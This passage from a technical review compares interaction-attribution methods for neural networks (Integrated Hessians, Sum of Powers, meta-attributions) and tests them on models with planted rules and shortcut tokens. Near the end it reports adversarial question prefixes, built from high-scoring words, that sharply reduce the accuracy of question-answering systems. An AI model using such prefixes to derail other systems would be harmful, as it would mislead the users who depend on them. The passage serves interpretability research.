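Completeness now applies twice. At the baseline φᵢ is zero, because nothing has moved, so the contributions to φᵢ add up to φᵢ itself:

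Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x) = φᵢ(x)

All the rows together add up to the full change in output, f(x) − f(x′). A feature's self term is its IG score minus the pair scores in its row, and Janizek and colleagues interpret it as the feature's main effect. If a feature interacts with no other, its self term equals its IG score.

In a text model, a token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding dimensions. Because IG is linear, the score for a pair of tokens is the sum of Γ over every combination of a dimension from the first token and a dimension from the second. Each pair of tokens therefore has 2,500 terms with 50-dimensional embeddings and 589,824 with 768-dimensional ones. A token's self term is the sum of Γ over all combinations within its own embedding, so it includes interactions between different dimensions of the same token, as it should if the token is the unit of explanation.

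For f = −0.5n − 2b + 3nb, the mixed second derivative is 3 everywhere, and αβ averages 1/4 over the two integrals, so each ordered pair gets 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. The gradient for "not" is −0.5 + 3b, which averages −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25. The gradient for "bad" is −2 + 3n, which averages −2 + 0.75 = −1.25.

| Score explained | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "bad" | Total (IG score) |
|---|---|---|---|
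| "not" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "bad" | 0.75 | −1.25 | −0.5 |

For g, the pair entries are zero and the self terms are 1 and −0.5. The two models therefore have different IH tables, even though their IG scores are the same.

### Leakage into the self terms

For f, however, these values differ from the effects defined earlier. The two pair entries total 1.5, only half the interaction of 3. The other half is included in the self terms, which are 0.25 and −1.25, while the individual effects are −0.5 and −2. This makes the self term for "not" positive, so a reader who took it as the effect of "not" by itself would wrongly conclude that the word raises the output.

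The leak occurs because the second pass moves both words. As a function of the input, the IG score of "not" is −0.5n + 1.5nb, where 1.5nb is its share of the interaction. That share is again a product of n and b, which IG splits equally, so 0.75 goes to "bad" and 0.75 stays with "not".

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the general rule. For a product of powers, the share of an ordered pair is the product of the two exponents divided by the square of the sum of all exponents. The self term's share is the feature's own exponent squared, divided by the same number. For x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ the two self terms together receive

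(a² + b²) / (a + b)²

of an effect that is all interaction. This fraction is never below one half, and it reaches one half only if the exponents are equal. For x₁x₂² it is 5/9. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, which has one very large exponent, about 98% ends up in the self terms and only 2% in the pair scores.

So doubling the pair scores is not a reliable correction. It works for f only because f contains a plain product, and nobody would know in advance whether a trained network does. Unequal leakage can also rank pairs in the wrong order, because a strong interaction with very uneven exponents may get a lower pair score than a weak one with even exponents.

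Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat the leak as a violation of an axiom they call the baseline test for interactions. If a model consists only of an interaction between two features, a method that scores pairs should give each feature alone a score of zero. In their repair, the analyst calculates the individual effects and pair interactions directly by setting features to their baselines, subtracts them from the model, and applies IH only to the remainder, which contains interactions among three or more features. For f, the remainder is zero and the repaired method returns −0.5, −2 and 3.

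### Networks with kinks, and the cost

IH runs into trouble with ReLU networks, which consist of flat pieces joined at kinks. The second derivative is zero on every piece and does not exist at the kinks, so the formula finds no interaction at all. Consider a network that responds only when both words are present:

h = ReLU(n + b − 1)

Its output is 0 with neither word or only one, and 1 with both, so the whole output is interaction. IG correctly gives each word 0.5. The IH formula gives the pair 0. It gives each self term about 0.15, because the gradient is 1 only where αβ exceeds one half. The four entries total 0.31, but the output changes by 1, so completeness fails as well.

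Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that approximates it:

softplus(x) = (1/k) × ln(1 + eᵏˣ)

The larger k is, the more closely softplus follows the kink in ReLU. The analyst makes the replacement only when computing the explanation, and the network needs no retraining. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the replacement hardly changes a network's outputs or first-order scores. In the example, a very sharp softplus gives each ordered pair about 0.17 and each self term about 0.33. The total is now 1, as it should be, but about 65% of the interaction is assigned to the self terms. Networks built with a smooth activation function such as GELU do not need the replacement.

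Janizek and colleagues prove that, for a network with one layer and d inputs, the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to d × k². Lowering k makes the network smoother, so explaining it takes less computation, but the smoothed network is less like the one that made the prediction.

IG requires one gradient calculation at each point on the path. IH needs second derivatives. For text, a program can compute them by differentiating each token's gradient term with respect to all embeddings at once, which yields a whole row of the table. A review of 100 tokens then takes 100 such passes per point. The double integral adds less computation than it might seem to, because α and β enter the pair formula only through their product u, so it reduces to a single integral over u with weight −u × ln u.

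Janizek and colleagues timed Integrated Hessians (IH) on a five-layer network with 5, 50 and 500 input features, computing scores for every pair of features in 1,000 samples. IH was slower than the existing methods with few features but more practical than most of them with many, because those methods need at least one separate run of the model for each pair, whereas a graphics processor can compute second derivatives in parallel. A sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which extends the Shapley value to pairs, did not finish for 500 features and would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours. But 500 features is small for text, where even the film reviews in Seldon's example have 5,000 input numbers. Baniecki and colleagues still list the prohibitive amount of computation as a drawback of methods that use input Hessians.

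### Sum of Powers

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a second method, Sum of Powers, which avoids the leak from the start. It scores a single feature by its individual effect. It scores a pair by summing the changes in each feature's IG score when the other feature is introduced.

For f, completeness gives "not" an IG score of −0.5 when it is the only word. Adding "bad" raises that score by 1.5, to 1. Adding "not" to "bad" also raises the score of "bad" by 1.5, from −2 to −0.5. The pair score is 3, and the single scores are −0.5 for "not" and −2 for "bad". For g, neither word's score changes when the other is added, so the pair score is 0.

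Unlike IH, this method holds "not" at full strength (n = 1) while "bad" moves from its baseline to its real value. The interaction contributes 1.5nb to the score of "not". Because only b changes, all of that contribution is assigned to "bad" and none to "not".

In a longer text, the effect of "bad" on the score of "not" can depend on which other words are present, so Sum of Powers averages this effect over the possible sets of other words, using the weights of the Shapley value. The method has scores only for single words and pairs, so it splits any interaction of three or more words among the pairs in that group. Each pair's share is proportional to the sum of its exponents, which gives the method its name. For x₁²x₂x₃, the pairs that include x₁ get 3/8 each and the remaining pair gets 1/4.

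The Shapley-Taylor index produces pair scores without gradients. It evaluates the interaction formula for two tokens with different sets of other tokens present and averages the results. Its single-token scores are also the individual effects, but it splits a three-way interaction equally among its pairs, so each pair in x₁²x₂x₃ gets 1/3.

If no interaction involves more than two tokens, the two methods give identical scores, so the gradients in Sum of Powers add nothing. For a two-word review, four runs of the model are enough to find the interaction exactly.

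Pair scores also have the same limitation as word scores, one level up. Suppose that three words are either present (1) or absent (0), and compare these models:

F₁ = x₁x₂x₃

F₂ = (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) / 3

F₁ and F₂ both output 1 when all three words are present. In both models, Sum of Powers and Shapley-Taylor give every single word a score of 0 and every pair a score of 1/3. But removing one word lowers the output to 0 in F₁ and only to 1/3 in F₂. A ten-token sentence has 55 single and pair scores, which cannot determine the 1,023 possible terms. Both methods can be extended to larger groups, but this takes more computation and produces more scores to read.

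Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derived Sum of Powers from its rule for dividing products, but reported no experiments with it. They proved that it is the only method that satisfies that rule, linearity and their continuity condition. They suggest that methods that assign larger interactions to pairs suit a search for strong pair interactions, and that a recursive method such as IH may suit someone who cares about interactions of every size up to the limit.

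### Meta-attributions and direction

Baniecki and colleagues extend the idea behind Sum of Powers to any attribution method that can run on masked inputs. Their method takes a token i and explains its score. It keeps i in place, masks different subsets of the other tokens, and records the score of i each time. The Shapley value of token j in this game is the meta-attribution j→i, the influence of j on the score of i. The score of i with every other token masked is its individual effect. By construction, the individual effect of i and all the influences on i add up to the original score of i.

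Hausken and Mohr had already divided the Shapley value among players in this way in 2001, and Baniecki and colleagues prove that their construction amounts to applying the Shapley value to itself. IH also decomposes each IG score. The meta-attributions add a fixed target, which prevents leakage, and can start from other attribution methods.

For f, the method starting from IG gives a score of 1.5 to both "bad"→"not" and "not"→"bad", with individual effects of −0.5 and −2. The two directional scores add up to the interaction of 3. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two directions always add up to the Sum of Powers score when the method starts from IG, and to the Shapley-Taylor score when it starts from the Shapley value.

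Their worked comparison uses the function x₁ + x₁x₂². On its own, x₁ contributes x₁ and x₂ contributes nothing. Writing I for the interaction x₁x₂², the main methods divide the output as follows:

| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂→x₁ | x₁→x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value applied to itself | x₁ + I/4 | I/4 | I/4 | I/4 | x₁ + I |
| Integrated Hessians | x₁ + I/9 | 4I/9 | 2I/9 | 2I/9 | x₁ + I |
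| Shapley-Taylor | x₁ | 0 | I for the pair | (same) | x₁ + I |
| Sum of Powers | x₁ | 0 | I for the pair | (same) | x₁ + I |
| Meta-attribution of gradient × input | x₁ | 0 | I | 2I | x₁ + 3I |
| Meta-attribution of IG | x₁ | 0 | I/3 | 2I/3 | x₁ + I |
| Meta-attribution of the Shapley value | x₁ | 0 | I/2 | I/2 | x₁ + I |

IH gives x₂ a self term of 4I/9, as large as the two pair entries together, although x₂ has no effect by itself. Every meta-attribution in the table assigns the individual effects correctly, but its pair scores are no more accurate than the attribution method it is built on. Gradient times input counts the interaction more than once, so its meta-attributions do too, and their total exceeds the output.

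Baniecki and colleagues present the uneven split of I/3 and 2I/3 as evidence that interactions are inherently directional. With two features, though, the influence of x₂ on x₁ is the part of the interaction that the original method had assigned to x₁. The Shapley value always splits the interaction equally, so its two directions are equal, while the split for IG depends on the exponents.

The earlier variant of f, with 3nb² in place of 3nb, has the same outputs as f on the four real texts. But its IG meta-attributions are 1 for "bad"→"not" and 2 for "not"→"bad", while both are 1.5 for f. The difference comes entirely from blends between baseline and text that no one will ever type. The direction of the scores therefore does not establish which word changes the meaning of the other, though an English speaker might expect it to reflect that "not" modifies "bad".

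The bivariate Shapley value of Masoomi and colleagues, an older directional measure, has a different problem. It divides the model's output instead of an attribution. For the function above, its x₁→x₂ score includes x₁/2, which remains even if the interaction is removed and x₂ has no effect.

### A transformer that adds integers

Baniecki and colleagues illustrate these differences on a transformer with one layer, one attention head and 760 parameters. It computes a + b or a − b for integers from −9 to 9, and its error is close to zero even on pairs of numbers left out of training. They also trained it to handle masks in any position. It predicts the average answer over the tokens that could replace a mask, and outputs 0 when all three positions are masked.

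We can therefore work out the correct explanation. A minus sign between two masked numbers should have no effect, because the numbers average to zero. If training used plus and minus equally often, −5 after a masked operator should also have no effect, because adding it and subtracting it cancel out. Together, "minus −5" raises the answer by 5, so the whole increase comes from the interaction between the operator and the number.

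IH identifies the pair but also gives the minus sign a nonzero self term, which should be zero. Shapley value meta-attributions correctly give −5 a small individual effect and attribute most of its score to the minus sign.

The demonstration also includes AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. It gives the minus sign a score of −4.94 and −5 a positive score, which is puzzling because the two tokens together raise the answer. According to its meta-attributions, the minus sign contributes 5.38 to the score of −5, and −5 contributes −1.95 to the minus sign's score. These total 3.43, well short of 5. The meta-attributions explain how AttnLRP's scores arise, and they need not equal changes in the model's output.

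The paper shows four sums of this kind, enough to show the leak in a trained network but too few to measure how often it misleads. The main obstacle to using the method on ordinary prompts is the amount of computation. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of tokens. For ten tokens, that means about 1,000 masked inputs and, with 50 steps of IG on each, about 50,000 gradient calculations. Baniecki and colleagues calculate exact values for fewer than 20 tokens and recommend sampling for longer inputs. On language-model prompts, they used 32 masked inputs for each token other than the target.

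The choice of mask also matters, because each way of removing a token defines a different game. In tests on models that match images with text, switching among three ways of masking changed the accuracy scores by no more than 0.05. The paper does not report the same comparison for language models.

### Phrase scores from a parse tree

*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) scores whole phrases instead of pairs. Most of the 2ⁿ − 1 groups of tokens in a sentence of n tokens are not meaningful, so the method scores only groups taken from a parse tree. The tree divides the sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. Below the words, it continues to tokens and then to the individual numbers in each embedding.

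The calculation has three stages. The first measures how steeply the output rises in the direction of a group S. Let z be the displacement from baseline to input for the numbers in S, with zeros for all others, and let ‖z‖ be its length. The raw score averages the slope in this direction along the usual straight path:

IDG(S) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + α(x − x′)) · (z / ‖z‖) dα

The second stage drops the sign of each group's raw score and divides by the total over all groups in the tree, so that the results sum to 1. Sikdar and colleagues call the result the group's dividend and intend it, for groups of several features, to measure how important their interaction is. In the third stage, the value of a phrase is the sum of the dividends of all groups inside it, including its own. The sign of the raw score appears only as a colour in the diagram, which shows whether the phrase counts for or against the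 predicted class.

The published equations imply something that the diagram does not suggest. Writing out the product in the first equation gives

IDG(S) = (1 / ‖z‖) × Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f / ∂xᵢ] dα = (1 / ‖z‖) × Σᵢ IGᵢ

where i runs over the numbers in S. The raw score of a phrase is the sum of its IG scores divided by the length of its displacement. No second derivative appears, and neither does the model's output on any part of the sentence. The later stages use nothing but these raw scores and the tree. Two models with the same IG scores on a sentence must therefore have the same phrase values, whatever their interactions.

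The models f and g are such a pair. With each word as a single number that moves from 0 to 1, both models give this result:

| Group | Sum of IG scores | Length of displacement | Raw score | Dividend | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| "bad" | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| "not bad" | 0.5 | √2 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 1 |

The phrase has a dividend of 0.19 in both g, where the words do not interact, and f, where their interaction is larger than either individual effect. If the two IG scores cancelled, the phrase's dividend would be zero however strongly the words interacted. The term comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose dividends in game theory are the interaction terms themselves. By his definition, the phrase would have a dividend of 3 in f and 0 in g. The equations do not support Baniecki and colleagues' description of the method as explicitly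 quantifying group interactions.

The axioms that Sikdar and colleagues adopt make the diagram harder to interpret. They require that no value be negative and that a group's value be at least the sum of its separate parts' values. Sikdar and colleagues argue that features cooperate to produce the prediction, and that a player who would do harm can always do nothing. But words in a sentence can weaken each other's effect. Even when they do, the diagram gives the phrase a value at least as high as the sum of its words' values, because the dividends added to get the phrase's value are never negative.

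The main example is the review "Frenetic but not really funny.", which an XLNet model classified as negative. The word values are 0.269 for "Frenetic", 0.137 for "but", 0.165 for "not", 0.099 for "really", 0.189 for "funny" and 0.138 for the full stop. The phrase "Frenetic but" has a value of 0.407, "not really funny" has 0.454, and the whole sentence has 1.

Subtracting the values of a phrase's parts from the phrase's value gives the phrase's own dividend. This is 0.001 for "Frenetic but", 0.001 for "really funny", and zero at the printed precision when "not" is added to "really funny". The phrase values are therefore almost exactly sums of word values. This is probably because each phrase gets only one dividend while each token gets 768, one for each of its numbers, so the phrases' dividends are a tiny part of the total. Even if we accept the dividend as a measure of interaction, this sentence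 has almost none, despite its "not".

The method needs little extra computation because it uses only the gradients that IG already computes. Sikdar and colleagues applied it to two text classifiers on three sentiment datasets and concluded that it captures negations and conjunctions effectively. They compared it with rival methods qualitatively, by checking which desirable properties each one has. Their reason, which Sundararajan and colleagues also gave for IG, is that a fault in the explanation method is hard to tell from a fault in the model or its training data. Testing on a model with a known interaction avoids this difficulty, since any disagreement with the known answer must come from the method.

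## Tests on models with known interactions

When a token gets an odd score on an ordinary model, the attribution method may be at fault or the model may really use the word in an odd way, and nobody knows such models well enough to tell which. Researchers therefore write a function by hand, or train a network on data that follow a rule they chose, and check whether the scores point to the known rule. Human annotators can't provide the same check because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, the words they mark as justifying an answer do not establish what the model relies on.

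Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, call a handwritten model a glass box and a model trained on controlled data a grey box. A grey box gives less certainty because perfect accuracy shows only that the network is right on complete inputs. IG also takes gradients at blends of input and baseline, where the training data do not constrain the network. A method's poor result can therefore be partly due to the network.

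A planted rule also doesn't determine how to divide an interaction between features. For x₁x₂², IG's splitting rule gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3, while the Shapley value gives equal shares. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) treats the equal shares as a bias, but only because it takes IG's shares as the ground truth.

### Exclusive or

Exclusive or (XOR) outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. For inputs of 0 and 1, this formula computes it:

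f = x + y − 2xy

Each input raises the output by 1 on its own, and the interaction is −2. A text version would be a program that flags a review if it contains an opening quotation mark or a closing one, but not both.

For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, both x and y rise from 0 to 1 along the path. The gradient with respect to x is 1 − 2y, which falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0. The same is true for y, so IG gives both inputs a score of 0. The input (0, 0) gets the same scores because it is the baseline. Yet at (1, 1), switching off either input changes the output from 0 to 1. In the review, deleting either quotation mark would trigger the flag.

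As with min(x₁, x₂) earlier, a score of zero does not prove that an input is irrelevant. In that example one input received credit, but here the scores give no sign that the model used either input. The Shapley value also gives 0 and 0, as does any complete method that treats the two inputs alike.

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients (IG) and Integrated Hessians (IH) on a neural network that represents XOR. IG with a baseline of zeros gave identical scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). IH gave a negative interaction at (1, 1), which distinguished the two inputs. The second derivative at the input itself showed no interaction, because the network's output is flat around all four possible inputs.

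For the formula above, IH gives each ordered pair −0.5 and each self term 0.5. The pair scores have the right sign but total −1 instead of −2, because IH assigns the other half of the interaction to the self terms.

Even if we knew that the interaction was exactly −2, we could not identify the rule without the individual effects. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction may mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. An example of the first case is the model x + y − xy, and an example of the second is x − xy, where y switches x off. Both have an interaction of −1, but y has an individual effect of 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

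Averaging the IG scores at (1, 1) over all four possible inputs as baselines removes the zeros. With (0, 1) or (1, 0) as the baseline, only one variable changes (x or y, respectively), and it scores −1. The other two baselines give zeros, so x and y each average −0.25. The scores now show that both variables matter. But x and y also average −0.25 each at (0, 0), so the scores still do not distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1).

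### Twenty interactions at once

Janizek and colleagues also tested IH on a simulated task with ten features, drawn independently from a normal distribution. The label is a sum of 20 terms with random weights, each combining a different pair of features. After training, a three-layer network's predictions correlated with the labels at above 0.99. The task had five versions, which combined the paired features by product, maximum, minimum, tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ) or cos(xᵢ + xⱼ).

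Janizek and colleagues scored the methods with an adaptation of Remove and Retrain, a benchmark that Hooker and colleagues designed for single features. In the original, the experimenter deletes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much its error rises. A faster rise indicates a better ranking. Interactions are harder to delete, because removing both features also removes their individual effects. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, for example, removing x₁ and x₂ does the most damage when every feature equals 1, although only x₃ and x₄ interact. They therefore kept the features unchanged, multiplied the chosen interaction term in the label by random noise, and retrained the network five times at each stage.

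IH competed with four other methods:

- the second derivative at the input
- contextual decomposition, which follows the contribution of chosen features through the layers
- Neural Interaction Detection, which looks for interactions in a network's weights
- a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index

According to the appendix, the sampled Shapley index did as well as IH. This contradicts the claim in the main text that IH beat all four methods on every version of the task, though the exception also appears in a caption there. The advantage of IH over that index is therefore its speed. Neural Interaction Detection was at a disadvantage because it produces one ranking for the whole dataset, while the other methods rank pairs separately for each example.

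This benchmark is a weak test of leakage. With products, IH assigns half of every interaction to the self terms, so the order of the pairs doesn't change. A mixture of x₁x₂ and x₁⁵x₂ would have been a harder test. The other four functions are not pure interactions relative to a baseline of zero. For example, tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ) changes when only one feature changes, so the noise also destroys individual effects.

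In a second experiment, Janizek and colleagues used five features and all ten pairs of them, with weights ranging in size from 10 to 1. They measured the rank correlation between the true interactions and those each method found. The whole-dataset columns use the average size of each interaction across all examples.

| Method | Products, whole dataset | Products, single examples | Min/max, whole dataset | Min/max, single examples |
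|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Second derivative at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.855 | n/a | 0.878 | n/a |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

The single-example columns are the relevant ones for explaining one review. The second derivative ranks the pairs perfectly over a dataset but is nearly useless for one prediction. For a product of two features, it equals the pair's weight whatever the feature values are, so it does not measure how much the pair contributes in a given example.

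The low value of 0.313 for IH on minimum and maximum functions may be partly due to how the test defines the true interaction. Janizek and colleagues appear to count the whole term, which for max(2, 1) would be 2. Subtracting the separate effects, 2 and 1, from that leaves an interaction of −1, which has the opposite sign.

### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted rules in text classifiers. They started from a set of short film-review texts averaging 20 tokens, a set of film reviews about ten times as long, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added new tokens such as #0 and #1 to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts, which they relabelled according to one of three rules:

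- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** #0 and #1 both appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The synthetic texts made each dataset 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues trained an LSTM and BERT (a transformer with about 109 million parameters) on the mixture. Both were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that all followed the planted rule. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the higher accuracy must have come from the planted tokens.

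This check is weaker for the two-token rules, because every test text contains both tokens. A model that read #0 or #1 and ignored the context token would also pass. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by inserting special tokens on their own into some of the real training texts without changing the labels, but they report no separate test of whether the model still ignored one of the tokens.

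Precision is the share of the rule's tokens that a method ranks in the top one for the single-token rule, or in the top two for the others. On a two-token rule, 0.5 typically means that the method found one token and missed the other. The table averages the published results over the three datasets, with logits as the output for IG. "Gradient length" is the length of each token's plain gradient vector, which needs no baseline.

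| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IG from zeros | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, IG from the unknown-word token | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| BERT, IG from zeros | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, IG from the padding token | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| BERT, IG from the mask token | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

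On the LSTM, IG almost always found the right token when the rule depended on one token, and was less reliable when it depended on two. Its results on BERT were much worse and depended heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, IG missed the single token more often than it found it, and interactions cannot explain that failure because the rule involves only one token. Using the mask token as the baseline improved results on all three rules, especially the single-token rule, but IG was still less reliable with two tokens than with one.

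Precision does not show how far down the ranking the second token can be. For the token-in-context rule on long reviews, IG with the mask baseline had a precision of 0.62 on BERT, but a reader would have had to go through the top 110 tokens, on average, to see both parts of the rule, compared with two for gradient length.

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 did not fix this and made almost no difference in most settings. With the zero baseline on BERT, IG had exactly the same precision as gradient times input on all nine combinations of rule and dataset. Bastings and colleagues do not explain the match. It may be because BERT rescales its embeddings to a standard size before the first layer. Shrinking them all together would then barely change the output until they were almost zero, and the path would add no information to the ranking. *Jacobian Scopes* describes a related problem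 in large language models, where gradients near the zero baseline are so large that they dominate the integral.

The choice of output also matters. On the toxicity data, IG with the mask baseline found BERT's single token 69% of the time when explaining logits, but only 27% when explaining probabilities. All these figures come from one trained model per setting and one run, so small differences mean little.

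Token scores can identify both tokens without showing the rule that combines them. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores do not reveal interactions, and they did not test methods designed to find them. Their results are more relevant to people who use IG to search for suspicious words. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models less dependent on shortcuts, treats the tokens with the highest IG scores as the shortcuts. It scores each token by the length of its IG vector, a variant that Bastings and colleagues did not test, so its accuracy in identifying shortcuts is unknown.

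### Brackets and palindromes

Jumelet and Zuidema tested pair scores directly. They trained small LSTMs to distinguish well-formed strings of symbols from corrupted ones until the networks made no mistakes on training or test data. Transformers gave similar results. The strings came from three artificial languages. In the identity language, the first two symbols must match and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is correct and "cabcb" is not. This rule closely resembles XOR because neither symbol is right or wrong by itself. In the bracket language, each round or square bracket needs a partner of the same type. The third language consists of palindromes whose second half uses different symbols, such as "abBA".

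The measure is the average relative rank. A symbol's relative rank is the position of its true partner among the symbol's pair scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Random scores give an average of about 0.5. Jumelet and Zuidema compared several baselines. One swaps symbols but preserves the structure, for example by turning every round bracket into a square one. Others average the scores over sampled strings, either well-formed or corrupted.

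| Language and method | Zeros | Swapped symbols | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | n/a | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Identity, Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | n/a | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets, Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | 0.665 |
| Brackets, Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.820 |
| Palindromes, Integrated Hessians | 0.505 | 0.637 | 0.693 | 0.535 |
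| Palindromes, Shapley-Taylor | 0.472 | 0.921 | 0.999 | 0.917 |

Zeros are a poor baseline for both methods, which explains part of IH's poor results. With better baselines, Shapley-Taylor comes close to perfect on all three languages, while IH does so only on the identity rule. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that IH consistently fails to retrieve the correct interactions. This is slightly too strong, since IH scores 1.00 on the identity rule with well-formed strings as the baseline. But that success is fragile, because IH falls below chance with corrupted strings.

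A method can also rank high without isolating an interaction. Group ablation, another method in the comparison, deletes two symbols and measures the change in output. This change includes the symbols' individual effects, yet the method scored 1.000 on brackets with swapped symbols. The ranking measure also assumes that there is always a partner to find, so it cannot show how often a method reports an interaction where none exists.

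### From planted rules to natural sentences

These text studies used models that are small by current standards. Recent work has planted known answers in newer models, often to test something other than token scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) taught invented facts and rules to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, to test methods that trace an answer back to training documents. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) released a dataset in which the right answer is known from grammar, because a verb's form depends on its subject, and used it to compare two alternatives to IG.

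*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) adds the control that the formal-language study lacked. It plants interactions of known size between attributes of a persona, such as gender identity and sexual orientation, in real answers from three language models. It also includes data with no planted interaction, where everything a method flags is a false positive. A similar test for pairs of tokens would show how often pair scores produce false positives.

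*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) includes IG in a comparison on GPT-2 Small, but scores features inside the network instead of tokens. It uses pairs of texts that differ by a known insertion or deletion. Attribution located inserted sentiment fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For deletions, the AUROC was only 0.520. IG has difficulty with absent features because a feature at its baseline value always scores zero.

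Natural sentences differ from all these tests in ways that could change which method does best. A planted token has one fixed meaning, whereas "bad" can be weak, ironic or part of a title. Words also tend to occur together, while the simulated features were independent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) demonstrates the effect of correlation with the function x + xy. As x and y become more correlated, its Shapley-based analysis extracts the interaction less well, although the formula still contains xy. Text generation adds a problem that doesn't arise for a classifier with a planted rule. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that the meaning of a score in generation depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the next token given the text so far or the influence of the original prompt.

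Baselines are also difficult to carry over. Swapping round brackets for square ones works because the two types have the same role, but "not bad" has no obvious counterpart. Jumelet and Zuidema tried their methods on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically. IH scored 0.577 with a zero baseline and 0.516 with a padding baseline, close to chance, while the Shapley interaction index scored 0.746 with a zero baseline. The zero baseline had done badly on the artificial languages but now gave some of the best results. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either tests on artificial languages do not predict how a method performs on real ones, or they do and RoBERTa uses grammatical links less than expected. Deciding between these explanations would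 require knowing which interactions RoBERTa had learned.

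## What trained language models show

Nobody has a list of the rules that an ordinary trained model has learned, so researchers check token scores by changing words that the scores mark as important or unimportant and seeing whether the model's answer changes. This can confirm a suspicion about particular words, but it seldom isolates an interaction between them, which requires running the model with every combination of the words present and absent.

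### Question words that models ignore

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues used IG to find faults in three question-answering systems, one each for images, tables and passages of text. The team included two of IG's inventors, Taly and Sundararajan. Their baseline replaced the question with padding embeddings and left the image, table or passage unchanged.

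An image that stays the same along the path gets no share of the output. If a question word matters only in combination with something in the image, the word's score includes their whole joint effect, so the scores can't show which part of the image the word depends on.

The image question-answering system chose among 3,000 frequent answers and was right on 61.1% of validation questions. It correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", but only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced low-scoring words to ask how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking, the system still answered "very".

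To test this on the whole validation set, they ranked words by how often each one was among the top-scoring words of a question, then deleted all but the top-ranked words. With only "color" left, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. But it kept 44.3% with no question at all, so most of the remaining accuracy came from the picture rather than the word.

The attacks are better evidence that the scores carry information. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote meaningless opening phrases from generic words that often scored high, and compared them with phrases made of low-scoring words:

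| Phrase placed before the question | Accuracy of the image system |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| High-scoring phrases, all three attacks combined | 19% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| Low-scoring phrases, all three attacks combined | 46.9% |

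The low-scoring phrases are shorter on average, which could explain part of the difference. But "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and the first did far more damage. The experiment doesn't compare IG with another way of choosing words, such as by their frequency in the training questions, so it doesn't show that the attacks needed IG.

The table system, Neural Programmer, translates a question into a short program of operations on the table. Its accuracy was 33.5%, and deleting words such as "a", "at" and "the" reduced it to 28.5%, because some of them triggered operations. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", for example, "at" triggered the operation "next". Four meaningless phrases built from trigger words, placed before or after the question, together reduced accuracy to 3.3%. Phrases built from low-scoring words reduced it only to 27.1%.

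IG also revealed a case where a model answered correctly for a bad reason. For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals", Neural Programmer selected the operation "first", which picks the first row of the table. The answer was right because the table happened to list nations in order of rank. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a version of the validation set with altered tables.

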